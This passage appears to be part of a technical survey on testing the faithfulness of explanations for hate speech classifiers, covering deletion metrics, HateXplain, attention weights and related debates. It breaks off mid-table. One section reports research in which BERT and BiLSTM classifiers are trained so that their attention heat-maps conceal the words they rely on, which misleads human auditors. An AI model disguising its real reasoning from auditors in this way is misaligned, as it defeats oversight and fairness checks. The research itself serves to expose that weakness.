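DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the definitions that the later hate speech work uses. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the rationale (the words that the explanation marks) and $m$ the probability of the label that the model chose for the full text. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale. Suppose a classifier gives "hate" a probability of 0.90 on the full post, 0.30 without the marked word, and 0.85 on the marked word alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good results, because higher is better for comprehensiveness and lower is better for sufficiency.

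The two scores can also disagree. Suppose a post contains two insults, and the classifier would call it hateful for either one alone. The predicted probability of hate is 0.90 on the full post, 0.88 without one insult, and 0.20 without both. An explanation that marks only one insult gets a comprehensiveness of 0.02, even though that insult is sufficient. The opposite happens with "send them home" and the invented scores used earlier to illustrate Shapley values. Removing "them" lowers the score from 60 to 0, while "them" alone scores only 12, so the word is necessary but far from sufficient.

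An explanation that marks the whole post has a perfect sufficiency of 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness. Researchers therefore fix the number of marked words, or average over several numbers. They also need a baseline, since deleting any words may lower the probability. DeYoung and colleagues used random scores as theirs. On film reviews, deleting the words chosen by LIME lowered the probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for random words. LIME runs the classifier on many copies of a text with random words missing, then fits a weighted sum to the results, so it is well suited to a test that removes words. DeYoung and colleagues offer sufficiency and comprehensiveness as a starting point and call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

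### HateXplain

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) applied these tests to hate speech. They collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with many far-right users, and had three crowd workers label each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. For posts that the majority considered hateful or offensive, workers also marked the words that justified the label. On average, they marked about 5.5 of a post's 23.4 tokens. To test the classifiers, Mathew and colleagues took the five highest-scoring tokens as the rationale.

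The table shows some of their results. CNN-GRU and BiRNN are older kinds of neural network. "Human match" is an F1 score for overlap with the words people marked.

| Model | Source of word scores | Accuracy | Human match | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | LIME | 0.595 | 0.361 | 0.421 | −0.051 |
| CNN-GRU | LIME | 0.627 | 0.385 | 0.316 | −0.082 |
| BERT | attention | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
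| BERT | LIME | 0.690 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT trained on human marks | attention | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT trained on human marks | LIME | 0.698 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

BERT trained on human marks was the most accurate model in the study, but its attention weights had the worst sufficiency, a measure of faithfulness. Mathew and colleagues conclude that LIME is more faithful than attention. LIME had better sufficiency in every model where they compared the two, but attention had slightly better comprehensiveness in ordinary BERT.

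The study has no random baseline, so it is unclear how much of BERT's 0.436 would come from deleting any five tokens out of 23. Comparing different models on these scores is also risky, because a model that gives its chosen label a probability of 0.50 can lose at most 0.50, while a more confident model can lose nearly 1. The negative sufficiency scores are odd too, since an accurate account of a decision should reproduce the model's confidence, not exceed it. CNN-GRU was more confident on five isolated tokens than on the whole post, and counts as the best model for that reason.

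The words that human annotators marked are an unreliable standard for plausibility. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports that agreement between HateXplain's annotators was 0.42 on labels and 0.49 on marked words, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a Portuguese dataset with two expert annotators and only two labels, agreement was 0.75 on labels and 0.62 on marked words. The labels may also contain many mistakes. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a model disagreed with the label on 597 of 1,922 HateXplain posts. Two researchers reviewed those 597 and considered 335 problematic, for instance because a post labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only disagreements, so this doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset. Mistaken labels don't cause this problem for comprehensiveness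 and sufficiency, which use the label the model chose, whether or not it is correct.

### Scoring phrases by deletion

Deletion can also test an explanation that scores phrases. In the University of Barcelona master's thesis *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, Ballestero Ribó (2025) ran this kind of test on a BERT classifier trained on the hateful and normal posts in HateXplain. The classifier correctly classified 90.3% of test posts.

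Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG) scores each node of a constituency tree. Like Integrated Gradients, it adds up the output's sensitivity as the input changes from a blank text to the real one, but it does this for all the words under a node together. The node's "dividend" is the size of this total divided by the sum of the sizes for all nodes. A node's score is its own dividend plus those of all the nodes below it, so the whole sentence always scores 1.

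Higher is better in every column of this table, because Ballestero Ribó reversed the sufficiency measure.

| Scores | Human match | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDG, words | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Shapley Additive Explanations, words | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients, words | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| IDG, phrases | – | 0.13 | 0.72 |

IDG's word scores were the most plausible of the three but the least faithful. Its phrase scores were about as faithful as the best word scores, and Ballestero Ribó takes this as a sign that the phrase scores capture more of what the model does.

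The way the thesis calculates these figures weakens both results. It scales the scores in a post to add up to 1, deletes every word that scores above a threshold, and averages the effect over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Suppose two methods rank the same insult first, and deleting it lowers the probability by 0.60. The first method gives the insult 0.6 of the total score, and the second gives it 0.2. The test then deletes the insult at 60% of the thresholds for the first method and 20% for the second, so the average drops are about 0.36 and 0.12. The first method looks three times as faithful because its scores are more concentrated, even though both methods rank the same word first.

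Phrase scores have another advantage in these tests because the top node of the parse tree covers the entire post and holds the entire score. Keeping that node leaves the post intact and deleting it removes every word, so the top level does very well without singling out any part of the post. Ballestero Ribó gives less weight to levels with long phrases, which reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. A comparison with randomly chosen phrases of the same lengths would show whether the parse tree helped.

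There is also a problem with IDG itself. Its published definition simplifies to

$$\text{IDG}(S)=\frac{1}{\lVert z_S\rVert}\sum_{i\in S}\text{IG}_i$$

where $\text{IG}_i$ is the ordinary Integrated Gradients score of input $i$ and $\lVert z_S\rVert$ is the distance between the phrase $S$ and its blank version. A phrase's dividend is therefore a rescaled sum of scores for its parts. Take one model that multiplies two inputs and another that averages them, and let both inputs go from 0 to 1. The first model needs both inputs together, while the second just adds up their separate effects. Integrated Gradients gives each input ½ in both models, so IDG gives the same tree for both. A high phrase score is not evidence that the classifier combined the words.

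### Newer tests with human marks

*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found a similar split between plausibility and faithfulness. On HateXplain, attention matched the human marks best, with an F1 of 0.60, but deleting the words chosen by Integrated Gradients caused the largest fall in probability, up to 0.74. Some of the tests let the number of marked words vary, and a method that marks more words will tend to produce a larger fall. The methods also disagreed about which words mattered. LIME's ranking had a near-zero or slightly negative correlation with the rankings from attention and the gradient-based methods, so at least some of these rankings must poorly predict the effect of deleting a word.

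In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) extended the work to Hindi and Telugu. They had people mark words in 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English posts and comments. They then trained classifiers to attend first to the marked words and then to the words selected by the paper's own explanation method. They report that the human marks improved both classification and explanations.

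The method runs the classifier on each single word, pair and triple of neighbouring words, and measures how much the output differs from the output for the full text. As published, the formula seems to give higher scores to less important words. In the example with probabilities of 0.90 for the full post and 0.85 for the marked word alone, the single-word part of the score is 0.05. If the word "the" alone gets a probability of 0.10, that part of its score is 0.80, so "the" looks far more important. The formula would make sense if the classifier read the text *without* each group of words, and the released program may do that.

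The faithfulness test also suits some languages better than others. Rehman and colleagues mask the top five tokens in every text, but the average Telugu comment has only 6.5 words. Masking leaves so little of these comments that many different explanations could get a high comprehensiveness score. The final explanation also includes words chosen by Llama 3.1, a separate language model. Adding them may bring the explanation closer to the human marks, but Llama's choices carry no information about the classifier.

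### Texts unlike anything in the training data

Deletion tests have the same weakness as Shapley values: they run the classifier on broken texts, such as "Max is an boy", that are unlike its training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the fullest version of this objection.

They imagine a BERT model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a judgement, a program replaces the word with a mask symbol and compares the two outputs. The model never saw a mask during this training, so its output for the mask depends largely on chance factors such as its random starting weights. One copy of the model might give the mask a probability of 0.50 and another 0.90. If both give the real word 0.95, the word's comprehensiveness is 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05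 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

When deleting a word changes a model's output, the resulting score is a fact about that model. Hase and colleagues accept this, but object that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, and the scores partly reflect something else. For someone auditing a hate speech classifier, a large fall in its output on a broken sentence doesn't establish that it will treat two real posts differently.

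**Sampled replacements.** One response is to fill the gap with words that are likely under a language model and average the classifier's output over several samples. Hase and colleagues compared this with four other ways of removing words, using ten trained copies each of BERT and RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and assumed that a smaller loss of accuracy meant a less unnatural input. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with mask symbols or hid them from the attention mechanism. With sampled replacements, accuracy was often more than 10 percentage points lower than with the best method.

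That result is weaker evidence against sampling than it seems. A language model might replace "dreadful" in a film review with "wonderful", which gives a natural review with the opposite meaning. A classifier that then changes its answer is right, but the test counts the change as an error. Sampling has a different weakness when the text is hate speech. A language model may replace one insult with another, and the original insult would then get a low comprehensiveness score even though it mattered.

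**Retraining.** Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on incomplete texts too, adding a copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of the words removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, and the models became much less sensitive to random deletions. Explanation scores also changed a lot, with LIME's comprehensiveness falling from 0.52 to 0.36 on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages and from 0.34 to 0.22 on a fact-checking task.

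Retraining produces a different model, so the difference is not simply an error in the first figure. The retrained model has learned to keep its answer when words are deleted, so deletions affect it less. Its explanations therefore cannot show why the original classifier flagged a post. Retraining could also do harm by teaching the model to call a fragment of a hateful post hateful even when only the word "Muslims" remains, which might strengthen the association that an auditor hopes to find and remove.

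Hooker and co-workers proposed another version of the test, which Hase and colleagues discuss. It deletes the supposedly important words from the training data too, trains a new model, and measures the loss of accuracy. This version evaluates many explanations together, so it can't assess the explanation of a single decision. The new model may also learn from other words that carry the same information, which would make a word that the original model relied on look unimportant.

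The experiments also showed that a program can easily optimise these scores. A search that tried random sets of words and kept the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. Deleting or keeping the words it finds does have a large effect, but because the search chose them for their score, the score is no longer an independent test of the explanation.

### What deletion does to a parse tree

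When a classifier takes a parse tree as input, deleting a word also changes the tree's structure. Replacing "African" with "American" in "Max is an African boy" affects only 38 of KERMIT's 104 subtrees. Deleting "African" and reparsing the sentence also removes the adjective node above the word and leaves the noun phrase with two children instead of three. As a result, 75 of the original subtrees disappear and 36 new ones appear.

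A fall in the "offensive" score could then come from the missing word, the missing adjective node, the new noun phrase or the ungrammatical "an boy". A researcher can avoid much of this by removing only the word and leaving the rest of the tree unchanged. That deletes exactly the 38 subtrees that contain "African", but it leaves an adjective node with no adjective, which no parser would produce for a real sentence.

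Deleting a word can change how the parser analyzes the words that remain. Without "kick", "Time to kick Islam out of Britain" becomes "Time to Islam out of Britain", and the parser may treat "Islam" as a verb. In a dependency tree, deleting "send" from "send them home" means the parser must assign a new root. Removing a whole phrase is safer when the phrase is optional, such as "in the park" at the end of a sentence, but removing a subject or a verb phrase usually isn't. These problems affect plain BERT less because it has no parser, though deleting a word still shifts the position of every later word.

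### Natural sentences and concepts

A test can avoid broken input by comparing two sentences that people might write. The KERM-HATE study did this by swapping "African" for "American". Natural pairs can also show whether a classifier takes account of context. HateCheck, for example, contains hateful sentences that call a group disgusting and harmless ones that tell somebody to stop calling the group disgusting.

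Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, gave 140 sentences of each type to three public RoBERTa classifiers, which they named Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval after their training data. For each classifier, they calculated the accuracy at every possible threshold for calling a sentence abusive and subtracted the average from 1. A classifier that separates the two types perfectly at every threshold scores 0, and one that cannot tell them apart scores 0.5. Jigsaw scored 0.40, Civil Comments 0.41 and TweetEval 0.50. Negative words about a group were in effect enough for TweetEval to call a sentence abusive.

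Writing such sentences takes time, so the researchers also tried a method that uses the classifier's internal vectors. They generated sentences of the form "[group] are [negative word]" and trained a linear model to separate the CLS vectors of these sentences from those of random tweets. This gave a direction in the vector space that represents the concept. They calculated how much the "abusive" score of 2,000 ordinary tweets would rise with a small step in that direction. The average rise was 0.15 for TweetEval, 0.05 for Civil Comments and 0.04 for Jigsaw, so this method identified the same classifier as the worst without labelled test sentences.

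It was less reliable for the other two. In a second experiment, Nejadgholi and colleagues tested disgust, anger, sadness and fear separately, with groups such as doctors and teachers. On the test sentences, the Jigsaw classifier relied less on each emotion than the Civil Comments classifier did. The concept method ranked them the other way round for all four emotions, although some of these differences may be noise. The direction may also represent more than the concept, because all the concept sentences share one short template and the random tweets don't.

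Natural pairs test a specific suspicion, such as over-reliance on negative words, and cannot check the importance a heat-map assigns to every word. A natural edit often changes the sentence's meaning too, so a different label may be correct. When the harmless and hateful versions differ in several words, the result doesn't show which word changed the prediction.

### Training a classifier on its own explanations

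In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) used word replacement to reduce false alarms. Their BERT classifier flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa as hate speech, apparently because it contained the word "black". They wanted to measure how much such a word contributes regardless of context, and then train the classifier to rely on it less.

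The measure is called sampling and occlusion. To score the word $p$ in the text $x$, a language model proposes different words for the positions around it. For each proposed context $x_\delta$, the program runs the classifier with $p$ present and with $p$ masked, and then averages the differences:

$$\phi(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\big[s(x)-s(x\setminus p)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the score for "hate" minus the score for "not hate". If masking "black" lowers $s$ by 2.0, 1.0 and 0.6 in three sampled contexts, $\phi$ is 1.2. A high value means that the word raises the score in many contexts, which is close to the definition of a trigger word. During training, Kennedy and colleagues add a penalty to the usual error $\mathcal{L}'$:

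$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}'+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2$$

The set $S$ holds 25 identity terms, including "muslim", "gay" and "women", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a term with a score of 2 adds 0.4 to the error, and one with a score of 0.5 adds 0.025.

They trained the classifier on 24,353 Gab posts and tested it for false alarms on 12,500 New York Times texts that contained the identity terms, assuming that none of these texts was hateful. In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated most of the experiments, largely with the original code. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs.

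| Training on Gab posts | Original: F1 | Original: false alarms | Reproduction: F1 | Reproduction: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 22.2 | 60.1 | 29.5 |
| Identity terms deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 10.2 | 57.8 | 15.7 |
| Penalty with masking only, no sampling | 64.1 | 10.6 | 56.5 | 9.8 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8 | 64.2 | 25.4 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 9.9 | – | – |

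In the original study, the stronger penalty cut false alarms by more than half with little loss in F1. The reproduction did not test that setting on Gab posts. With the weaker penalty, false alarms fell by 4.1 percentage points instead of 5.4, which is less than the typical variation between single runs. The gain in F1 was larger than in the original.

Results were worse on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The penalty reduced false alarms from 7.7% to 4.6% in the original experiment, but they rose slightly in the reproduction, from 8.1% to 9.1%. The evidence therefore supports a benefit of uncertain size for the Gab classifier, but no consistent benefit for the Stormfront one.

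### Whether better behaviour validates the explanation

Training on the scores changed the classifier's behaviour in the intended way, which is some evidence, though not proof, that the scores were accurate. If the scores for identity terms had been unrelated to the false alarms, reducing those scores would probably not have helped. The New York Times texts are also an independent check, because the penalty was not calculated on them.

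But the penalty trains the classifier to give similar outputs with and without an identity term, which should reduce false alarms about identity terms whether or not $\phi$ explains a particular decision. Deleting the terms from all texts reduced false alarms about as much, without using any explanation. A more informative experiment would apply the same penalty to 25 other common words. If false alarms fell just as much, the choice of words would not have mattered.

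The scores after training can't serve as confirmation either, because training has pushed them towards zero. Kennedy and colleagues point out that words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" became more important, which suggests to them that the classifier had learned more from context. But the new top 20 also included "alive", "ought" and "stayed", which are hard to see as signs of hate speech, so the classifier may have exchanged some trigger words for others.

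In HateXplain, BERT became better at separating harmless posts about a group from toxic posts about other subjects after it learned from human marks. Its score rose from 0.709 to 0.745, where 1 is perfect. But its attention weights matched the human marks less well and did worse on both faithfulness scores. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* also found fewer false alarms on posts that mention identity groups, but cautions that its deletion tests are not causal validation.

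### Reasons that language models state in words

A general-purpose language model can classify a post and also explain its answer in words. Rehman and colleagues asked three such models to list the words that made a post hateful. In a Hindi comment saying that dogs are allowed to bark, people marked the words for "taking offence", "dogs" and "barking", but the models marked only "dogs". Comparing the models' choices with people's measures plausibility. Rehman and colleagues didn't calculate comprehensiveness or sufficiency for these models because they couldn't get probabilities through the prompts. Asking a model the same question many times could provide an estimate of those probabilities. If it answers "hate" in 90 of 100 runs on the full post and in 30 of 100 after someone deletes the listed words, comprehensiveness is about 0.60.

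Counterfactual edits can test reasons that are more than a list of words. Suppose a model labels "Max is an African boy" offensive and gives its insulting tone as the reason. If the model labels the same sentence with "American" inoffensive, the group mattered and the stated reason left it out. If it labels both offensive, the edit gives no evidence that the label depends on the group, but the tone may still not be the real reason. To test that, a researcher would have to change the tone while keeping the group, and check whether the label changes as the stated reason implies. The researcher should also present each version in a separate conversation, since otherwise the model could adjust its second answer to match the first.

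## Attention weights as explanations

Using attention weights to explain a transformer's decision takes the least extra computation of any method, because the classifier already computes them. A program can colour each word by its weight after a single run, without deleting or replacing any words. BERTviz, which the KERMIT study compared with heat parse trees, displays these weights. Some hate speech systems go further and present the words with the highest weights as the reasons for a label.

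Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights can be treated as explanations. High weights tend to fall on parts of the text that matter, but exceptions are so common that a weight alone is weak evidence about a decision. Most of the experiments used recurrent networks, and their results may not carry over to newer transformers such as BERT.

### A weight is not a contribution

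Written out for a single token with query $q$, the attention formula gives the weight on token $i$ and the resulting mix $o$ as

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad o=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are that token's key and value. Take the text "African boy", which makes three tokens with CLS at the front (leaving out the separator). Suppose each key has four numbers, so $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 2, and multiplying the CLS query with the three keys gives 4, 2 and 0. Halving these gives 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

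Now suppose the value vectors have two numbers each, and the score for "offensive" is the first number of the mix minus the second.

| Token | Weight | Value vector | Score of the value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.67 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| African | 0.24 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.24 |
| boy | 0.09 | (−1, 3) | −4 | −0.36 |

CLS has the highest attention weight but the smallest effect, while "boy" has the lowest weight and the largest effect, and it counts against the label. The weight scales a token's value vector in the attention output, but the token's effect also depends on the size of that vector and on how the rest of the classifier uses it.

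In BERT, the attention-weighted mix is only one of many steps. A residual connection adds each token's previous vector to the output of the attention layer, so information the CLS vector picked up in the first eleven layers can survive the twelfth, whatever the weights there. A word can also reach CLS indirectly, through another word. Suppose "boy" takes half of its mix from "African" in one layer, and CLS takes 40% of its mix from "boy" and nothing from "African" in the next. About a fifth of the CLS mix then comes from "African", but a heat-map of the later layer shows a weight of zero for that word. In some heads, the weights follow dependency relations, but they still show only where the head took its information from, not whether the label depended on it.

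The recurrent networks in the debate are simpler. They read a text word by word, usually in both directions, and carry a running state from each word to the next. Many have a single attention layer, which gives each word one weight and adds up the weighted states just before the output. This should be the easiest case for attention as an explanation because there are no later attention layers, but the state at each word may already contain information from the whole text.

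### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations, mainly on BiLSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

The first test compared the ranking of words by attention with two other rankings, one based on the gradient and the other on how much the output changes when a word is left out. Across seven classification datasets, the average rank correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leaving words out. For film reviews, the correlation with the gradient was 0.37, which means the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

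In networks that process each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation between attention and the gradient rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that much of the trouble comes from the recurrent part, which blends the words together before the heat-map assigns each blend to a single word. They acknowledge that a text's many unimportant words add noise to rank correlations. But the same noise should affect the two other measures, and on nearly all the datasets these agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

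For the second test, they shuffled the weights 100 times and kept everything else in the network fixed. For one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight and the output was 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights typically changed this output by only 0.006. They then used a search program to look for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For this review, the program found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste". For many texts in most of the datasets, the new weights were close to the maximum possible distance from the originals, 0.69 on the scale they used.

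Very different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose the states for three words have scores of 1, 2 and 3. Putting all the weight on the second word gives an output of 2, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third. These two sets of weights do not overlap, so the distance between them is the maximum of 0.69. Longer texts have many more such combinations. If the recurrent part has also spread the same information across all the states, almost any weights will give the same answer.

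Detecting diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. Changing the attention weights changed the network's output for patients it had identified as diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those notes revealed the diagnosis. A hate speech classifier that relies on one slur might behave the same way, though they did not test one.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained network had produced the alternative weights, because the search had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and had found a new set for each text separately. They also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. In the three-word example, another set of weights would also give 2, but that does not change which weights the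 network used. This is a fair point, but it does not fully answer the shuffling test, because if almost any weights give the same output, the weights the network used did not determine it.

They also tested whether the networks needed attention by retraining them with equal weights on every word. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the two news datasets. They dropped both news datasets, because attention can hardly explain the decisions of a network that works as well without it.

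Their main experiment met their own objection by training a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions while using different weights. The network minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where the first term measures how far the two networks' predictions differ, the second measures how far their weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On all four remaining datasets, they found networks whose weights were on average at least 0.4 away from the originals and whose F1 scores were within 0.01 of them. Networks trained only to copy the predictions ended up between 0.04 and 0.10 away. So a trained network can reach almost the same predictions with very different weights, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the earlier search had exaggerated how easy this is.

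They then tested whether the original weights were more useful than the alternatives. They gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and measured the network's F1 score.

| Weights in the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
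| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain useful information about the words, since they beat the alternatives on three datasets and tied on the fourth. But that does not make them faithful. The BiLSTM computes its weights after processing the whole text, so they may encode its prediction. If it put its weight on "dull" whenever it classified a review as negative and on "charming" whenever it classified one as positive, the simpler network would do well with these weights, even if the BiLSTM had based its classification on other words.

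The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful one, and that, given their results, anyone looking for a single faithful explanation should be cautious.

### Removing the items with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether the weights indicate which inputs to the attention layer matter, even if each input already combines information from several words. They tested classifiers on reviews and Yahoo questions, with five or ten possible labels. Their main networks apply attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences.

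Setting the highest sentence weight to zero and scaling up the others so that they again added up to 1 changed the label for only about 9% to 14% of texts, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Doing the same to a random sentence's weight changed the label even less often. When only one of the two changes affected the label, it was usually the one to the highest weight, so the weights identified influential sentences better than chance.

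Removing a sentence may leave the label unchanged even if the network used that sentence, because another sentence on the same topic may be enough for the right label. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one by one, in order of importance, until the label changed. With a good ranking, the label should change after few removals.

In networks that mixed information between words before the final attention layer, ranking the weights by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight worked better than ranking by the weights themselves. In every such network, the gradient needed fewer removals to change the decision at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. Part of this advantage is built into the test, since the gradient estimates the effect of changing a weight and the test changes weights. But attention still often missed a smaller set of items that would have changed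 the decision. In networks without such mixing, attention generally did as well as the gradient or better, which fits the pattern Jain and Wallace found.

None of these three studies tested a transformer. Serrano and Smith explicitly leave open whether attention with many heads and layers, as in BERT, behaves differently.

### Training a network to hide the words it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did include BERT. They chose a set of words for each task, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and penalised the network during training for putting attention on them. With one attention layer, the penalty is

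$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log(1-A)$$

where $A$ is the total weight on the chosen words. With $\lambda$ at 1, the penalty is 0.69 if these words have half of the attention and 0.01 if they have 1%. Nothing in the penalty discourages the network from using the words.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons, so gender was a useful clue. In another task, they added a random Wikipedia sentence to each film review sentence and chose all the review's words as the ones to hide. The table shows results with $\lambda$ at 0.1. For BERT, it gives the attention from CLS in the head with the most attention on the words to hide.

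| Network and task | Attention before | Attention after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy without the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, occupation | 50.3% | 0.08% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| BERT, occupation | 99.7% | under 0.001% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| BiLSTM, film reviews | 77.7% | 0.04% | 76.9% | 60.6% | 49.1% |
| BERT, film reviews | 96.2% | under 0.01% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 50.4% |

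The last row shows this most clearly. BERT could not have classified the reviews correctly without using their text, but its attention weights suggest that it relied almost entirely on the Wikipedia sentence. The BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy on this task.

Even without the penalty, BERT's attention weights can support very different conclusions, depending on whether a heat-map shows a single head or the average across heads. In occupation prediction, gender words received 99.7% of the attention in the head that attended to them most, but only 13.9% on average.

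Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students heat-maps from the BiLSTMs and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of predictions from the ordinary network and for none from the network trained to hide gender. They agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.97) but were wrong about the second network. They rated its misleading heat-maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4).

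The simpler networks had two ways of using the words while giving them little attention. In a task where the label was the person's gender, the researchers set all the trained BiLSTM's attention weights on gender words to zero, and it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because the recurrent part had already copied the information into the vectors of neighbouring words. A network without a recurrent part could not do this, so it learned longer vectors for the gender words. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 has as much effect as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. The researchers did not trace how BERT used the words.

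Ordinary training has no such penalty, so this experiment doesn't show that attention usually conceals important words. The result matters most when the people who built a classifier want to hide what it relies on. A company could train its hate speech classifier to put no attention on identity terms and then offer the heat-maps as proof of fairness. Replacing "African" with "American" in test sentences would still expose the classifier's reliance on those terms.

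### Adding value vectors and gradients

One repair, from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), a study of transformers, is to multiply each attention weight by the length, or norm, of the vector it applies to. In the worked example, this gives 0.15 for CLS, 0.55 for "African" and 0.28 for "boy", so CLS correctly drops from first place to last. But lengths are never negative, so the score cannot show that "boy" counts against the label.

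Multiplying each weight by its gradient can show this. In the example, the gradient for a token is the score of its value vector, so the products are 0.07, 0.24 and −0.36, the same as the contributions in the table. They match exactly only because the score in the example is a simple sum. With more layers, the gradient describes only the effect of a very small change, and it may not predict what happens when the word is removed.

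Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked whether scores have the right sign. For each input, they removed the item with the largest absolute score. They counted a violation if the score was positive but the probability of the predicted label rose, or if the score was negative but the probability fell. The table shows how often this happened. The last column covers questions about images, where an item is usually a region of the image.

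| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × size of the gradient, ignoring its sign | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient, ignoring its size | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Attention weights are always positive, so they cannot show when the item with the highest weight counts against the label. On Yelp, it did so in almost a third of the reviews. This matters even if attention weights were never designed to show direction, because readers of a hate speech heat-map can easily take every highlighted word as a reason for the label. Scaling the weights by vector length did about as badly as raw attention, because the scaled weights are also always positive.

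The scores in the third row are also always positive, but they produce far fewer violations than plain attention. Much of the improvement therefore comes from choosing a more influential item, not just from giving it a sign. Liu and colleagues found that violations became more common as they added layers. They tested transformers only on questions about images and used recurrent and convolutional networks for text, so the low violation rates for Yelp and news may not hold for BERT. The test also examines only one item per input, so a method could pass it and be wrong about all the other words.

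### Changing the classifier instead

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, changed the classifier to make its attention more informative. They gave each word $x_i$ in the vocabulary a learned score $s_{x_i}$ that is the same in every sentence, and used it to scale the word's share of the mix:

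$$c=\sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i} h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector for word $i$ in context. They tried this with five kinds of network, including BERT with an extra attention layer on top. The table shows the average percentage of a text's tokens that they had to delete, in order of importance, before the label changed. Lower is better. "Scaled" is the simplest of their three versions, and MLP is the network that processes each word separately.

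| Network | Attention | Attention × gradient | Scaled: attention | Scaled: attention × gradient |
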